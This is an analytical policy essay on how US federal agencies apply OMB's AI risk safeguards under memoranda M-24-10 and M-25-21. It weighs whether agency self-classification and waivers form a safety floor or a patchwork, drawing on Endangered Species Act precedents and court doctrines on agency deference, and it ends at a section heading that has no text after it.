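# Agency-by-Agency AI Risk Standards in the United States: Safety Floor or Patchwork

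## Who sets AI safeguards inside the US government

Federal agencies largely govern their own use of AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues government-wide instructions to agencies, writes a common list of safeguards for risky uses. Each agency then decides which of its uses are risky and how the safeguards apply to them. This arrangement covers systems that screen job applicants, flag suspected benefit fraud, identify criminal suspects and help diagnose patients. Whether it works is in dispute. Agencies can use their knowledge of their own work to fit the safeguards to it, but those that find the safeguards a nuisance have some room to avoid them by defining their uses as not risky.

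Both OMB and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central human resources agency, influence which safeguards apply to AI in federal hiring. In its current memorandum, M-25-21, OMB presumes that AI used for pre-employment screening is "high-impact," a label that triggers testing before use, a written study of the system's effects and a route of appeal for rejected applicants. In August 2026, OPM told agencies that using AI to read résumés, check them against minimum qualifications and summarize candidates is generally not high-impact, provided that an official independently reviews the application record and decides on that basis. OPM's chief information officer described the advice as help for "overly cautious" agencies, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

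OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) presents OPM's own assessments, formed in consultation with OMB, but leaves each agency responsible for its own determination. The agency that wants a tool therefore decides whether the tool needs the safeguards, and two departments with the same software can reach different conclusions.

Federal agencies use AI themselves, and some also regulate its use by others, as the Food and Drug Administration does with AI in medical devices. OMB's memorandum M-25-21 covers only the government's own use. For example, it does not apply when an agency examines an AI tool to see whether the tool violates the law, but it does apply when an agency uses that same tool to assess someone else. The discussion below focuses mainly on the government's own use, because a single office sets minimum standards for nearly all agencies and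 the agencies publish yearly lists of the AI they use. It also covers rules for private firms for comparison.

### Where the authority comes from

The authority for these safeguards dates from December 2020, when President Trump's Executive Order 13960 set principles for trustworthy AI in agencies and required them to list their uses of AI each year. The same month, Congress passed the AI in Government Act, which requires OMB to issue a memorandum on agency use of AI. It also requires agencies to publish plans for following the memorandum every two years until 2036. In 2022, Congress passed the Advancing American AI Act, which made the yearly list, called the use case inventory, a statutory requirement.

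In March 2024, under the Biden administration, OMB issued the first full memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10. In January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which directed OMB to revise M-24-10. On April 3, 2025, OMB replaced it with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21.

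Congress required a memorandum and an inventory but left the content of the safeguards almost entirely to OMB. A new administration can therefore rewrite them without a vote in Congress, as one did in 2025.

Each agency's Chief AI Officer maintains the inventory, sets up the process for classifying uses, tracks those classifications centrally and oversees compliance. The same official must also promote AI adoption and, in OMB's words, "champion their agency's AI goals." Large agencies also have an AI governance board that includes privacy, civil rights and legal staff. The deputy secretary chairs it, and the Chief AI Officer is vice-chair.

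### The seven minimum practices

The safeguards apply only to high-impact AI. OMB defines this as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on civil rights and privacy; access to things like housing, credit, employment and critical government services; health and safety; critical infrastructure; or strategic assets. OMB presumes that fifteen categories of use are high-impact, including law enforcement risk scores, medical diagnosis, immigration risk assessments and fraud detection in government services. Agencies must apply seven minimum practices to high-impact AI.

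The agency must test the system before deployment, in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes, and write a plan for reducing the risks. Vendors often don't share their code and data, in which case the agency can query the system and study the outputs, or give the vendor test data and get the results back.

It must also complete an AI impact assessment, the most detailed of the seven. The assessment covers the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, the costs, and a schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official then signs to accept the risk.

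After launch, staff must keep testing the system and periodically review it, where feasible, for declining performance, security problems and possible violations of privacy or civil rights law. They must also watch for changes in how people use it, since a tool that was safe in one setting may not be in another. Operators need training specific to the system, at intervals the agency chooses.

The remaining three practices concern the people who oversee, use or are affected by the system. Agencies must provide human oversight suited to the use and, when practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm. OMB recognizes that waiting for a person would sometimes defeat the purpose, as with a safety mechanism that must act immediately, but the agency must still determine who is accountable for it. When appropriate, people affected by AI-enabled decisions must have access to timely human review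 and a chance to appeal, and an agency can extend an existing appeals process to cover this. Agencies must also give end users and the public a way to provide feedback, where appropriate, and must use that feedback.

Four of the seven carry a qualifier of the "where feasible" or "when appropriate" kind, and the agency judges when the qualifier applies.

OMB gave agencies 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document that they had put the practices in place. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality." The memorandum contains no other penalty, and OMB stated that it creates no rights for the public, which affects whether anyone could enforce it in court.

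### What OMB fixes and what each agency decides

The division of labor is clearest when set out decision by decision.

| Decision | What OMB fixes | What the agency decides |
|---|---|---|
| Is the use high-impact? | The definition and the fifteen presumed categories | Whether a particular use meets the definition, including whether to take it out of a presumed category |
| How much testing is enough? | That testing happens before deployment and reflects expected real-world outcomes | The method, the depth and the passing standard |
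| Who reviews the impact assessment? | Someone inside the agency who did not help develop the system | Which person, from which office |
| Who accepts the risk? | That an official signs | Which official, at the "lowest appropriate level" |
| Can a pilot skip the practices? | Limited scale and duration, certification by the Chief AI Officer, a choice to opt in or out when possible | What counts as limited, and which practices are practicable anyway |
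| Can the agency waive a practice? | Two permitted grounds, a written risk assessment, a report to OMB within 30 days, yearly recertification | Whether the facts meet either ground |

OMB approves none of these decisions in advance. It can ask for documentation, and agencies must publish summaries of their waivers and of their determinations that a presumed use is not high-impact, as far as law and policy allow. M-25-21 is inconsistent about how those determinations reach OMB. The main provision requires an official to notify the Chief AI Officer in writing, and the Chief AI Officer to give the determination to OMB "upon request." The table of deadlines at the end calls for agencies to report determinations directly to OMB every year. An agency could cite the main provision to justify sending less.

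The Chief AI Officer can overrule a downgrade at any time and put the use back under the practices. This makes the officer the main check on colleagues who want to avoid the paperwork, but the officer is also responsible for speeding up adoption.

Agencies have built different procedures on this base. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026), written for the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organization, compares several of their compliance plans. At the General Services Administration, which runs much of the government's shared technology and purchasing, waiver requests go to both the Chief AI Officer and a senior board, and a dedicated AI safety team reviews potential high-impact uses. The Department of Labor designed its own impact assessment form, which assigns each use a risk category. The Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, a small body that supervises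 people on probation and parole in Washington, was still writing its waiver procedure. Langevin accepts that risks differ by sector and that agencies need room to evaluate them, but she objects to differences in procedure that follow from an agency's staffing and budget.

Agencies may also go beyond the minimum, and the Department of Homeland Security has. Its AI directive bans improper large-scale monitoring or tracking of individuals, while M-25-21 has no such ban. A revision that took effect in September 2026 kept the ban but allowed the department's Chief AI Officer to waive any requirement in the directive, including the ban, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that these waivers require no independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices,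 no public notice and no expiration date. Waivers must still be consistent with government-wide policy, so on paper the officer can waive only the requirements the department added to M-25-21. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, doubts that this limit will hold, since a capable official can write a justification that explains away any conflict.

### What falls outside

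The minimum practices do not cover some of the government's most consequential AI. OMB encourages intelligence agencies to follow them but does not require it. M-25-21 also excludes AI that is part of a national security system, whichever agency uses it. This legal category includes systems for intelligence work, military command, weapons and classified information. The exclusion predates the current administration. When commenters on the draft of M-24-10 asked for broader coverage, OMB (2024) agreed that such systems need proper management but said the laws behind the memorandum did not allow it to include them.

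In 2024 a separate framework filled that space. Under the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, every federal use of AI fell either under M-24-10 and its successors or under the national security framework. President Trump rescinded the memorandum and its guidance in June 2026. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he ordered a replacement policy within 90 days, which should be as consistent as possible with M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate." National security officials thus decide how closely their own rules follow the civilian ones.

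The seven practices apply to the Defense Department's AI outside national security systems, but the department does not have to list its individual uses in an inventory. M-24-10 still required it to publish aggregate figures, including how many of its unlisted uses affected rights or safety and whether they complied. OMB dropped that requirement in 2025, so outsiders now have much less information about these uses.

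The rules also have smaller gaps. Basic and applied research is exempt unless its purpose is to develop an AI application for agency use. Software that follows only rules written by people does not count as AI, however much it affects someone's benefits. The statutory definition of an agency excludes government-owned, contractor-operated laboratories and the Federal Election Commission, but it includes other independent regulators, which Executive Order 13960 had left out. For the inventory, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) tells agencies to "err on the side of inclusion" when they are unsure whether to report a use.

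### What changed in 2025 and what stayed

Much of the 2024 structure survived the change of administration. Both memoranda include Chief AI Officers, governance boards, yearly inventories, the "principal basis" test, impact assessments, testing before deployment and the duty to stop non-compliant uses. Both also allow a waiver if a safeguard would, on balance, leave people's safety or rights worse protected, or if it would get in the way of essential agency work to an unacceptable degree. The wording of these two grounds is the same in both, although Langevin describes the new waiver standard as more permissive. She is right that the pilot exemption is new. Under M-24-10, agencies could use pilots as a final stage of testing, with safeguards in place.

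M-25-21 requires fewer practices than M-24-10, which had separate categories for AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety, with extra duties for the rights category. Under M-24-10, agencies had to test for significant differences in performance between demographic groups and reduce those that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias. They also had to tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them, and let people opt out in favor of a human where practicable. M-25-21 drops all of these as stand-alone requirements, along with the duty to give the public plain-language notice. On discrimination, it keeps only an entry in the impact assessment and a general duty to monitor for legal violations. A rejected applicant may still be able to appeal under M-25-21 but has no guarantee of learning that AI was involved.

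M-25-21 is stricter than M-24-10 in a few ways. It merges the rights-impacting and safety-impacting categories, so the requirements for appeals and public feedback, which had applied only to rights-impacting AI, now cover safety uses too. It also drops the provision that let agencies ask OMB for an extension of up to a year. However, it gave all agencies sixteen months beyond the original deadline of December 1, 2024.

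The biggest change is who can take a use off the list. Under OMB's 2024 rules, only an agency's Chief AI Officer could decide that a presumed use did not qualify. The officer could not delegate the decision, had to base it on a documented risk assessment of that specific system, and had to report it to OMB within 30 days. Now any "appropriate agency official" can make the decision and notify the Chief AI Officer in writing.

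OMB also narrowed the presumption. The 2024 version covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" the outcome of a listed activity, while the 2025 version covers AI that already serves as a principal basis for a decision, so an agency can argue that the presumption never applied to a tool. OMB also removed some entries from the list, including voting infrastructure, emotion detection, the monitoring of students and recommendations on child custody. Uses like these can still be high-impact if they meet the general definition, but agencies no longer have to rebut a presumption that they are.

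## What makes a minimum standard a floor, and the case for and against agency choice

A floor is a minimum that no agency can choose to fall below, though any agency may exceed it. The definition depends on who can lower the standard, not on how high the standard is. A rule that every agency must try a hiring tool on ten old applications before using it would be a weak safeguard, but it would be a floor if no agency could opt out. The seven minimum practices in M-25-21 require far more, but they are a floor only if agencies cannot exempt themselves. Agencies will sometimes break any rule, but that does not by itself prove there is no floor, as long as someone notices and makes them stop.

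A patchwork is a set of rules under which similar risks get different protection for reasons unrelated to the risk. It is reasonable for a hospital to test a diagnostic system more heavily than a parks office tests its website's search box. But if two departments use the same software on the same sort of job application and only one tests it, because its lawyers are more cautious or its budget is bigger, an applicant's protection depends on which department has the vacancy. With a floor, agencies could still differ above the common minimum for no good reason, but that is much less worrying than leaving some people with no protection.

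Gaming a rule means defeating its purpose, either by meeting its wording or by moving outside its scope. An official who fills in an impact assessment by copying the vendor's brochure meets the wording. An official can also avoid the rule by describing a scoring tool as "informing" caseworkers who in fact follow the score nearly every time, because the tool then no longer looks like the principal basis for a decision. Both officials may be acting in good faith, since gaming is defined by its effect on the rule's purpose. Downgrading a tool isn't always gaming, because OMB's presumed categories are broad and include some tools that carry little risk.

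### Different safeguards, or no safeguards

Agencies can differ in what their safeguards consist of and in whether the safeguards apply at all. Before deployment, a hospital might compare a diagnostic system's output with diagnoses that specialists later confirmed. A benefits office might count how many of the people its fraud detector flagged had done nothing wrong, and a police agency might measure how often its face-matching software picks a stranger. All three have tested before deployment, as OMB requires, and it would make no sense to make them run the same test. If a fourth agency decides that its fraud detector is not high-impact and runs no test, it has dropped the safeguard rather than tailored it.

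Most arguments for agency choice defend differences in what standards require, and people often use these arguments to defend differences in how agencies apply them. Langevin's objection to unequal procedures relies on a similar distinction.

An agency's choice about a standard's content can amount to an exemption. M-25-21 lets each agency set the passing standard for a test, and an agency could set it so low that every tool passes. So a floor has to limit how far content can vary, even if it leaves the method to the agency.

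### Four tests of a floor

A minimum standard works as a floor if it passes four tests, on coverage, content, exit and enforcement. The Endangered Species Act of 1973, which limits what federal agencies may do to rare animals and plants, is a useful comparison because Congress wrote it to bind agencies whose main missions are different. Law professor Eric Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, examines the Act as one way to make agencies take a neglected duty seriously.

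A rule passes the coverage test if an agency cannot avoid it by defining a risk as outside the rule's scope. An agency cannot do this if someone else decides what the rule covers, or if coverage depends on facts that an outsider can verify. When an agency wants to build a dam, the Fish and Wildlife Service, a separate agency whose mission is conservation, decides which fish are endangered and whether the dam threatens them. For AI, M-25-21 supplies a definition and a list of presumed categories, but the agency that uses the tool applies them.

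Under the content test, someone other than the agency must be able to check whether it has complied. A requirement to "consider" accuracy fails because no one can prove that an official did not consider it. A requirement to record an error rate and compare it with a passing mark written down before testing would qualify, even if each agency picks its own measure and mark. Compliance is harder to check when the goal is vague. Outsiders can easily confirm that an impact assessment exists, but they would need to know a good deal about the system to judge whether the assessment describes the effects on civil liberties honestly.

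Exit concerns exceptions. A floor can have them, since a rule without any would sometimes do harm, but they should be hard to get and require a stated reason. If writing a waiver takes an afternoon and completing the safeguards takes six months, busy people will write waivers. Under the Endangered Species Act, an agency that wants an exemption has to go before a special committee. As of Biber's article, the committee had granted two in almost thirty years, and a court later overturned one of them. Congress can also grant an exemption itself. In 1978, the Supreme Court stopped the nearly finished Tellico Dam, on which the government had spent more than $110 million, to protect an endangered fish. Congress later exempted the dam through a provision in a spending bill. That exemption was hard to get, and everyone could see that Congress had made the choice.

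The enforcement test is whether someone outside the agency can detect a failure and correct it. A journalist may learn from a use case inventory that a risky tool has no safeguards, but cannot make the agency add them. OMB can, but it may never hear of the tool. The Endangered Species Act lets private citizens sue, so an agency that ignores the Fish and Wildlife Service's findings risks a court order.

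A standard has to pass all four tests, because people who want to avoid it will exploit any test it fails. The Endangered Species Act does well on exit and enforcement, but Biber reports that gaming has occurred through coverage. Critics found that agencies consulting each other under the Act tended to define the proposed project narrowly and overstate how well the species was doing, which made a finding of serious harm less likely.

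### Two agencies with thirty uses each

Poor coverage can make an agency's other numbers look good. Suppose two agencies each use AI in 30 ways that seriously affect people. Agency A labels all 30 uses high-impact and completes the safeguards for 27, a rate of 90 percent. Agency B labels only 6 high-impact and completes the safeguards for all of them, a rate of 100 percent, even though its other 24 uses also seriously affect people.

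| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Consequential uses | 30 | 30 |
| Uses labeled high-impact | 30 | 6 |
| Labeled uses with safeguards complete | 27 | 6 |
| Reported compliance (complete ÷ labeled) | 90% | 100% |
| Share of consequential uses protected (complete ÷ consequential) | 90% | 20% |
| Uses the agency must stop at the deadline | 3 | 0 |
| Uses still running without safeguards | 0 | 24 |

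Agency B reports perfect compliance but protects only one in five of its consequential uses. The share of uses protected is the share labeled times the share of labeled uses that comply, which is 100% × 90% for Agency A and 20% × 100% for Agency B. A compliance report gives only the second of these shares. If OMB pooled the two agencies' reports, it would find that 33 of 36 labeled uses complied, or about 92%, although only 33 of the 60 consequential uses, or 55%, were protected.

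This happens because the agency decides which uses count in the denominator. Agency A could reach 100% by finishing the safeguards for its last three uses, which might take months of testing. Or it could decide that those uses are not high-impact, which would take only a memo and change nothing for the people affected. M-25-21 strengthens the incentive to reclassify because it requires agencies to stop high-impact uses that do not comply. As the last two rows of the table show, the careful agency has to stop using three tools, while the careless one keeps all of its own.

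The example assumes that both agencies have 30 consequential uses. In practice, an outsider sees that one agency labeled 30 uses and another labeled 6, and the second agency may do less risky work. A low count is a reason to look more closely, preferably at uses the two agencies have in common. Agencies can also label too many uses. An agency that applied the label to its spelling checkers would spend its reviewers' time on trivia, and OPM's advice to "overly cautious" agencies addresses this kind of concern.

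### The case for agency choice

The argument for letting agencies decide has four premises: risks differ by setting, agencies know their own settings, variety among agencies produces lessons, and one central rule can be wrong everywhere at once. Each is partly true, but some justify more agency choice than others.

The risks of AI clearly differ from one use to another. A false alarm in cancer screening usually leads to another scan, while a false alarm in fraud detection can hold up the money someone needs for rent. A single accuracy threshold for both would be too strict for one or too lax for the other. This supports letting the hospital and the benefits office run different tests, but not letting either decide whether to test. It is also a weak argument for agency choice where agencies do the same thing. Nearly all of them hire people, and an applicant whom software wrongly screens out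 suffers much the same harm at any of them.

The premise about knowledge has better support. Congress often splits authority among agencies, and Freeman and Rossi's *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012) suggests that some legislators do this to draw on each agency's expertise, accepting some waste and inconsistency in return. For AI, the point applies to classification as well as to testing. Whether a score is the principal basis for a decision depends on whether the caseworker reads the file or just clicks "accept." People outside the office cannot easily see that, so an OMB analyst would have to rely on the agency's description.

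The objection is that supplying the facts and judging them are separate jobs. Under the Endangered Species Act, the agency with the project describes it, and the Fish and Wildlife Service decides how the project would affect the species. The people who know the setting best are also often the ones who asked for the tool, and they can know how a benefits office works without knowing how a model fails on unusual cases. Agencies also tend to know little about matters outside their main mission, as Biber found at the Forest Service.

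Freeman and Rossi report several arguments for overlapping authority. Agencies can act as "laboratories" for policy ideas, an argument the legal scholar Neal Katyal used to defend dividing antitrust work between the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. Competition among agencies can bring out information. Overlap can also insure against one agency's failure. In one example, the bureau that regulates offshore drilling neglects its safety standards, but a Coast Guard inspection of the same rig catches the problem. Another argument is that interest groups find it harder to capture several regulators than one.

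Most of these arguments depend on agencies having overlapping jurisdiction, so they apply poorly to the government's own use of AI. The Coast Guard example works because two agencies look at one rig. When an agency classifies its own fraud detector, no second agency has the job of reviewing it. The protection against capture is also weaker. A software vendor would have to persuade dozens of agencies to get lenient treatment across the whole government, but only one to sell that agency a tool without safeguards. Agencies do try different procedures and could still learn from one another, but only if they publish results that others can compare. Failed experiments also harm the people subject to them, and a rejected applicant gains nothing from the lesson. Freeman and Rossi are themselves cautious about overlap, citing the political scientist James Q. Wilson's view that it is hard to tell good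 redundancies from bad ones.

OMB's recent memoranda illustrate the risk that a central standard imposes one mistake on every agency. This happened in 2025 if OMB was wrong to drop the demographic testing requirement, and in 2024 if the rules in M-24-10 were too heavy.

But a floor only stops agencies from doing less than the minimum. If OMB sets the minimum too low, an agency can do more, as the Department of Homeland Security has with its own AI directive. If OMB sets it too high, tightly controlled waivers can handle the cases where it does harm. Mistakes in a central standard are also easy to find, and OMB can fix one with a single revision, while hundreds of separate misjudgments are spread across agencies' files. Letting agencies decide separately may not make their errors independent either, because they buy from the same vendors and face the same pressure to adopt AI.

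The arrangement's survival is not much evidence in its favor either. In Freeman and Rossi's account, divided authority arises and lasts because congressional committees want power for the agencies they oversee, legislators like to claim credit and shift blame, and statutes pile up over the years. The result, they write, "may be something no one would vote for again."

### The case against

The most obvious objection to agency choice is that the agency that wants a tool also judges its risk. Critics have blamed similar arrangements for well-known disasters. A Cato Institute review of Christopher Carrigan's book *Structured to Fail* describes three regulators with conflicting duties, among them Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, which had to both promote and oversee the nuclear industry. A Chief AI Officer faces the same conflict between promotion and oversight. But these failures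 are weak proof that conflicting duties cause disasters because, as Biber points out, nearly every federal agency has conflicting goals, including the many that never make the news.

There is also a serious argument that separating the duties can make things worse. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) uses a mathematical model to study agencies with competing missions. In the model, ambiguous priorities harm performance, but one organization can still do better than two when the tasks need coordination, and coordination matters most when the ambiguity does the most damage. The paper does not measure real agencies, but its result fits AI, since a safety office far from the work might demand tests that the program's data cannot support, or miss problems that caseworkers complain about every day.

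The closest American precedent for self-review on this scale is the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, under which each agency studies the environmental effects of its own major projects, much as each now writes impact assessments for its own AI. Biber finds mixed evidence on how well these reviews work. They seem good at producing small changes that benefit both the agency and the environment in projects already under way, but poor at changing an agency's plans and priorities. They have worked best where Congress, the public or the courts put pressure on the agency, and he counts the right to enforce the procedures in court among the main reasons for whatever success they have had. If AI reviews follow this pattern, they will lead to better instructions for operators and cleaner data but will seldom stop an agency from using a tool it wants. They may do less than the environmental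 reviews, because M-25-21 itself gives the public no enforceable rights.

#### Why secondary duties lose

Even an agency with no bias toward its own tools may neglect their safeguards. Biber explains this kind of neglect using the economics of delegation. Suppose an official has four tasks and a boss who rewards measured results. The boss can measure three accurately and the fourth only with large errors. Work on the first three reliably shows up in the official's rating, while work on the fourth may not, so the official does less of it. If the fourth task also makes the other three harder, the official has a further reason to avoid it. Biber concludes that agencies will do too little of whatever is hard to measure and interferes with easily measured goals.

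This distortion can appear even in a diligent agency that is not captured by industry and sincerely shares Congress's goals, as long as Congress cannot be sure the agency shares them and has to rely on measurements. Agencies could in principle avoid it by learning to measure the neglected goal, but Biber doubts that they often will. Some goals cannot be measured at a reasonable cost. Agencies that cannot pay private-sector salaries attract staff by offering a clear mission, which makes other goals feel like distractions. Old habits and professional training have the same effect.

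His main case is the Forest Service, which Congress set up to protect watersheds and produce timber. In 1960 and again in 1976, Congress added goals such as wildlife and recreation. Timber is easy to count, and the Service judged its field staff partly by whether they met timber quotas. It kept increasing the cut through the late 1970s and the 1980s. In the 1970s, biologists warned that logging old forests threatened the spotted owl, but the Service was slow to collect information about the bird. Change came mostly from outside the agency. Environmental groups sued, and the courts forced the Fish and Wildlife Service to list the owl and then halted many logging projects. The Forest Service's timber production fell sharply, while its spending on wildlife research rose.

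If Biber is right, busy agencies that use AI will neglect appeals and independent review first. An agency can easily count the tools it has launched and the staff hours they save, but almost nobody can count the wrongful refusals that a safeguard prevented. Testing a system before launch and training its operators help the tool do its job, so an agency has its own reasons to do both, whereas appeals and independent review mainly slow things down.

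Biber acknowledges a weakness in the Forest Service case, which is that the Service may have been doing what Congress and the White House really wanted. Congressional committees and the Reagan administration pressed it to cut more timber, and part of its budget depended on timber sales. Similarly, the White House has told agencies both to speed up AI adoption and to protect the public, and an agency that skimps on protection may be reading its instructions correctly. Biber replies that Congress is often unhappy with how agencies balance their goals and takes steps to correct it, and that surveys and other evidence from inside the Forest Service show a preference for timber that outside pressure does not fully explain. This reply is weaker for AI, since M-25-21 came from a White House whose stated aim was to speed up adoption. If agencies that skimp on protection are doing what the White House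 wants, the real minimum is lower than the written one, and outsiders could not learn this from reading the memorandum.

#### Giving another agency a say

If an agency neglects a secondary duty, one remedy is to involve another agency that has it as its main duty. *Public Agencies As Lobbyists*, by J.R. DeShazo and Jody Freeman (2005), examines this remedy at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses private hydropower dams. Congress had told FERC to weigh environmental protection along with power, but the commission had concentrated on approving licenses quickly. In 1986, the Electric Consumers Protection Act required it to take more serious account of comments from state and federal fish and wildlife agencies.

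According to Biber's summary of the findings, FERC then consistently attached more environmental conditions to licenses, and the increase accompanied greater participation by the wildlife agencies. A separate study, *Testing theories of agency behavior* (2001), analyzes 933 recommendations that wildlife agencies made on 72 dams relicensed between 1980 and 1996. It finds that the new law substantially altered FERC's decisions, while the arrival of the Clinton administration had a mixed effect. In this case, the change in procedure seems to have mattered more than the change of president.

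This is some of the best evidence that outsiders can change an agency's behavior, but it has limits. DeShazo and Freeman's statistical analysis leaves out lawsuits, which may have caused some of the change. FERC was also licensing other people's dams, and an agency may defend its own software more stubbornly. Biber adds that the agency making the decision can ignore advice, and might do so more often as the stakes rise. The agencies giving advice also tire of fighting. For example, reviewers at the Environmental Protection Agency have been reluctant to criticize other agencies' environmental studies harshly.

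Applicants for dam licenses also pushed back. A 2005 law lets parties to a licensing case propose alternatives to the conditions that federal resource agencies impose, and demand a trial-type hearing on those conditions, according to *Hydropower Relicensing* (2010), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

OMB could have more influence than the wildlife agencies did because it can do more than advise. Since the early 1980s, it has reviewed other agencies' draft regulations to see whether their benefits justify their costs. Biber reports that almost half of the rules OMB reviewed under President Clinton changed, including nearly nine in ten from the Environmental Protection Agency between 1998 and 2000. Agencies also hired their own analysts to answer OMB's questions. OMB had this influence because presidents cared about the result and because it reviews agencies' budgets. The Council on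 Environmental Quality, another White House office, was supposed to raise environmental performance across the government but, without similar presidential interest, had little effect beyond its formal duties. OMB's ability to enforce AI safeguards therefore depends less on M-25-21's wording than on whether the White House wants them enforced.

#### Unequal means

The remaining objection to agency choice doesn't depend on agencies' motives. Safeguards take skilled people, and some agencies have few of them. Langevin notes that some of the agencies with the fewest resources run tools that matter most to poor and marginalized people. If those people get weaker safeguards, the rules are a patchwork, since an agency's budget has nothing to do with how badly its software could hurt someone.

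Defenders of agency choice can reply that a common minimum does not give agencies the staff to meet it. It may even be hardest on small agencies, which have to learn how to test a system whether they run two tools or two hundred. This is a good argument for shared testing staff and common forms, but a poor one for letting small agencies do less, because the people affected by their tools face the same risk. Staff shortages can also reduce coverage, because an agency that lacks the resources for the safeguards can easily avoid a breach by deciding that its tools are not high-impact. Its records would then show fewer risky uses than it has.

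### What outside checks cost

The best reply to the case against agency choice is that outside checks can also do damage. Biber cites the political scientist Robert Kagan's study of the expansion of the Port of Oakland in California. Several agencies could each veto the dredging, and each cared about a single goal. After years of environmental reviews, lawsuits and arguments among officials, nobody had settled whether or how the dredging could go ahead. Something similar could happen to a useful medical tool if privacy, civil rights and security offices could each block it and none was responsible for the patients who went without it.

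Oakland is an extreme case, and the Endangered Species Act better shows how a strict outside check works day to day. A 1993 study counted over 73,000 consultations between the wildlife agencies and other agencies in about five years. In roughly 130 of them, the wildlife agencies found that a project could threaten a species' survival, and 18 led to the end of a project. These figures counter the fear that an outside check would bring government to a halt, but they are also what one would expect if the Fish and Wildlife Service was giving way to political pressure, as Biber believes it often did. In the few large conflicts where citizens sued, such as those over the spotted owl and the Tellico Dam, the Act forced agencies to change what they were doing.

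## Who has the last word on what the rules mean

Who can correct an agency that misreads a rule depends largely on the kind of rule. Citizens could sue over the Tellico Dam because Congress had put the duty to protect endangered species in a statute, and judges decide what statutes mean. Judges seldom rule on memoranda to agency heads, which is where OMB put its AI safeguards.

### Four kinds of rule

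A statute is a law that Congress passes. Congress can also give agencies the power to issue regulations, which bind the public much as statutes do. Before issuing a regulation, an agency usually has to publish a draft and consider the public's comments, a procedure called notice and comment. Guidance explains how an agency reads a law or plans to use its discretion, and it does not have the force of law. An internal directive is an order from senior officials to their staff. An agency that uses software to screen its own job applicants has to read rules of all four kinds.

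| Kind of rule | Example in federal hiring | Who can correct an agency's misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination | Courts, which decide the meaning for themselves, and Congress, which can amend the law |
| Regulation | OPM's hiring regulations | Courts, which sometimes accept the issuing agency's reading |
| Guidance | OPM's August 2026 advice on AI in hiring | The office that issued it, and courts when they interpret the law behind it |
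| Internal directive | M-25-21 | OMB, the agency's own leaders and the President, but courts only in unusual cases |

### From *Skidmore* to *Loper Bright*

A court defers to an agency when it accepts the agency's reading of a law because the agency administers that law. The Supreme Court has changed its position several times on when judges should defer.

In *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), seven workers at a Texas meatpacking plant wanted overtime pay for nights they spent on call in case of fire. The official who administered the wage law had published his views on when waiting counts as work. The Court held that such views do not bind judges but can guide them. How much a view counts depends on how carefully the official considered the question, how good the reasoning is, and whether the view matches the agency's other statements.

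Forty years later, in *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), the Court went much further. The Environmental Protection Agency had let each factory treat all its smokestacks as a single source of pollution, and the Clean Air Act was unclear on whether this was allowed. The Court held that if Congress had answered a question directly, judges had to follow that answer. If not, they had to accept the agency's answer as long as it was reasonable, even if they would have read the law differently. An agency could also switch to another reasonable reading later.

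In *Auer v. Robbins* (1997), police sergeants in St. Louis claimed overtime, and the Secretary of Labor explained in a brief to the Supreme Court how the department read its rule on salaried staff. The Court accepted that reading, holding that an agency's interpretation of its own regulation controls unless it is plainly wrong or inconsistent with the regulation. Critics objected that an agency could write a vague regulation and decide afterwards what it meant. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), a case about a Marine veteran's disability benefits, the Court kept *Auer* but narrowed it. Judges must first use every ordinary method of interpretation and find the regulation still ambiguous. Even then, they defer only to a reasonable reading that is the agency's official position, draws on its expertise and reflects its considered judgment.

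The Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended *Chevron* deference. The case concerned a federal law that lets the government require fishing boats to carry observers, which the fisheries agency read as also letting it charge some herring boats for the observers' pay. The justices held six to two, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, that judges must exercise their own judgment and may not defer to an agency just because a statute is ambiguous. The majority reasoned that ambiguity is often accidental and does not show that Congress wanted the agency to choose the meaning.

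Courts may still give weight to agencies' views. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* points out that the Court repeatedly endorsed doing so under *Skidmore*. A statute may also give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to do what is "appropriate." A judge then checks only that the agency stayed within the limits Congress set and acted reasonably. *Loper Bright* concerned statutes, so *Kisor* still applies to regulations.

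Even under *Chevron*, courts usually refused to defer when many agencies administered the same statute. The Freedom of Information Act applies to nearly every agency, so none can claim special expertise in it, and deferring to each could give one sentence dozens of official meanings. The Privacy Act, which agencies must apply to their own records, is also widely shared. In *Collins v. National Transportation Safety Board* (2003), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., extended the concern about conflicting interpretations to some specialized statutes. Banking regulators with overlapping powers under one law, for example, could give the same bank different answers. The court was more willing to defer where each agency supervised a separate group.

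### One reading for the whole country

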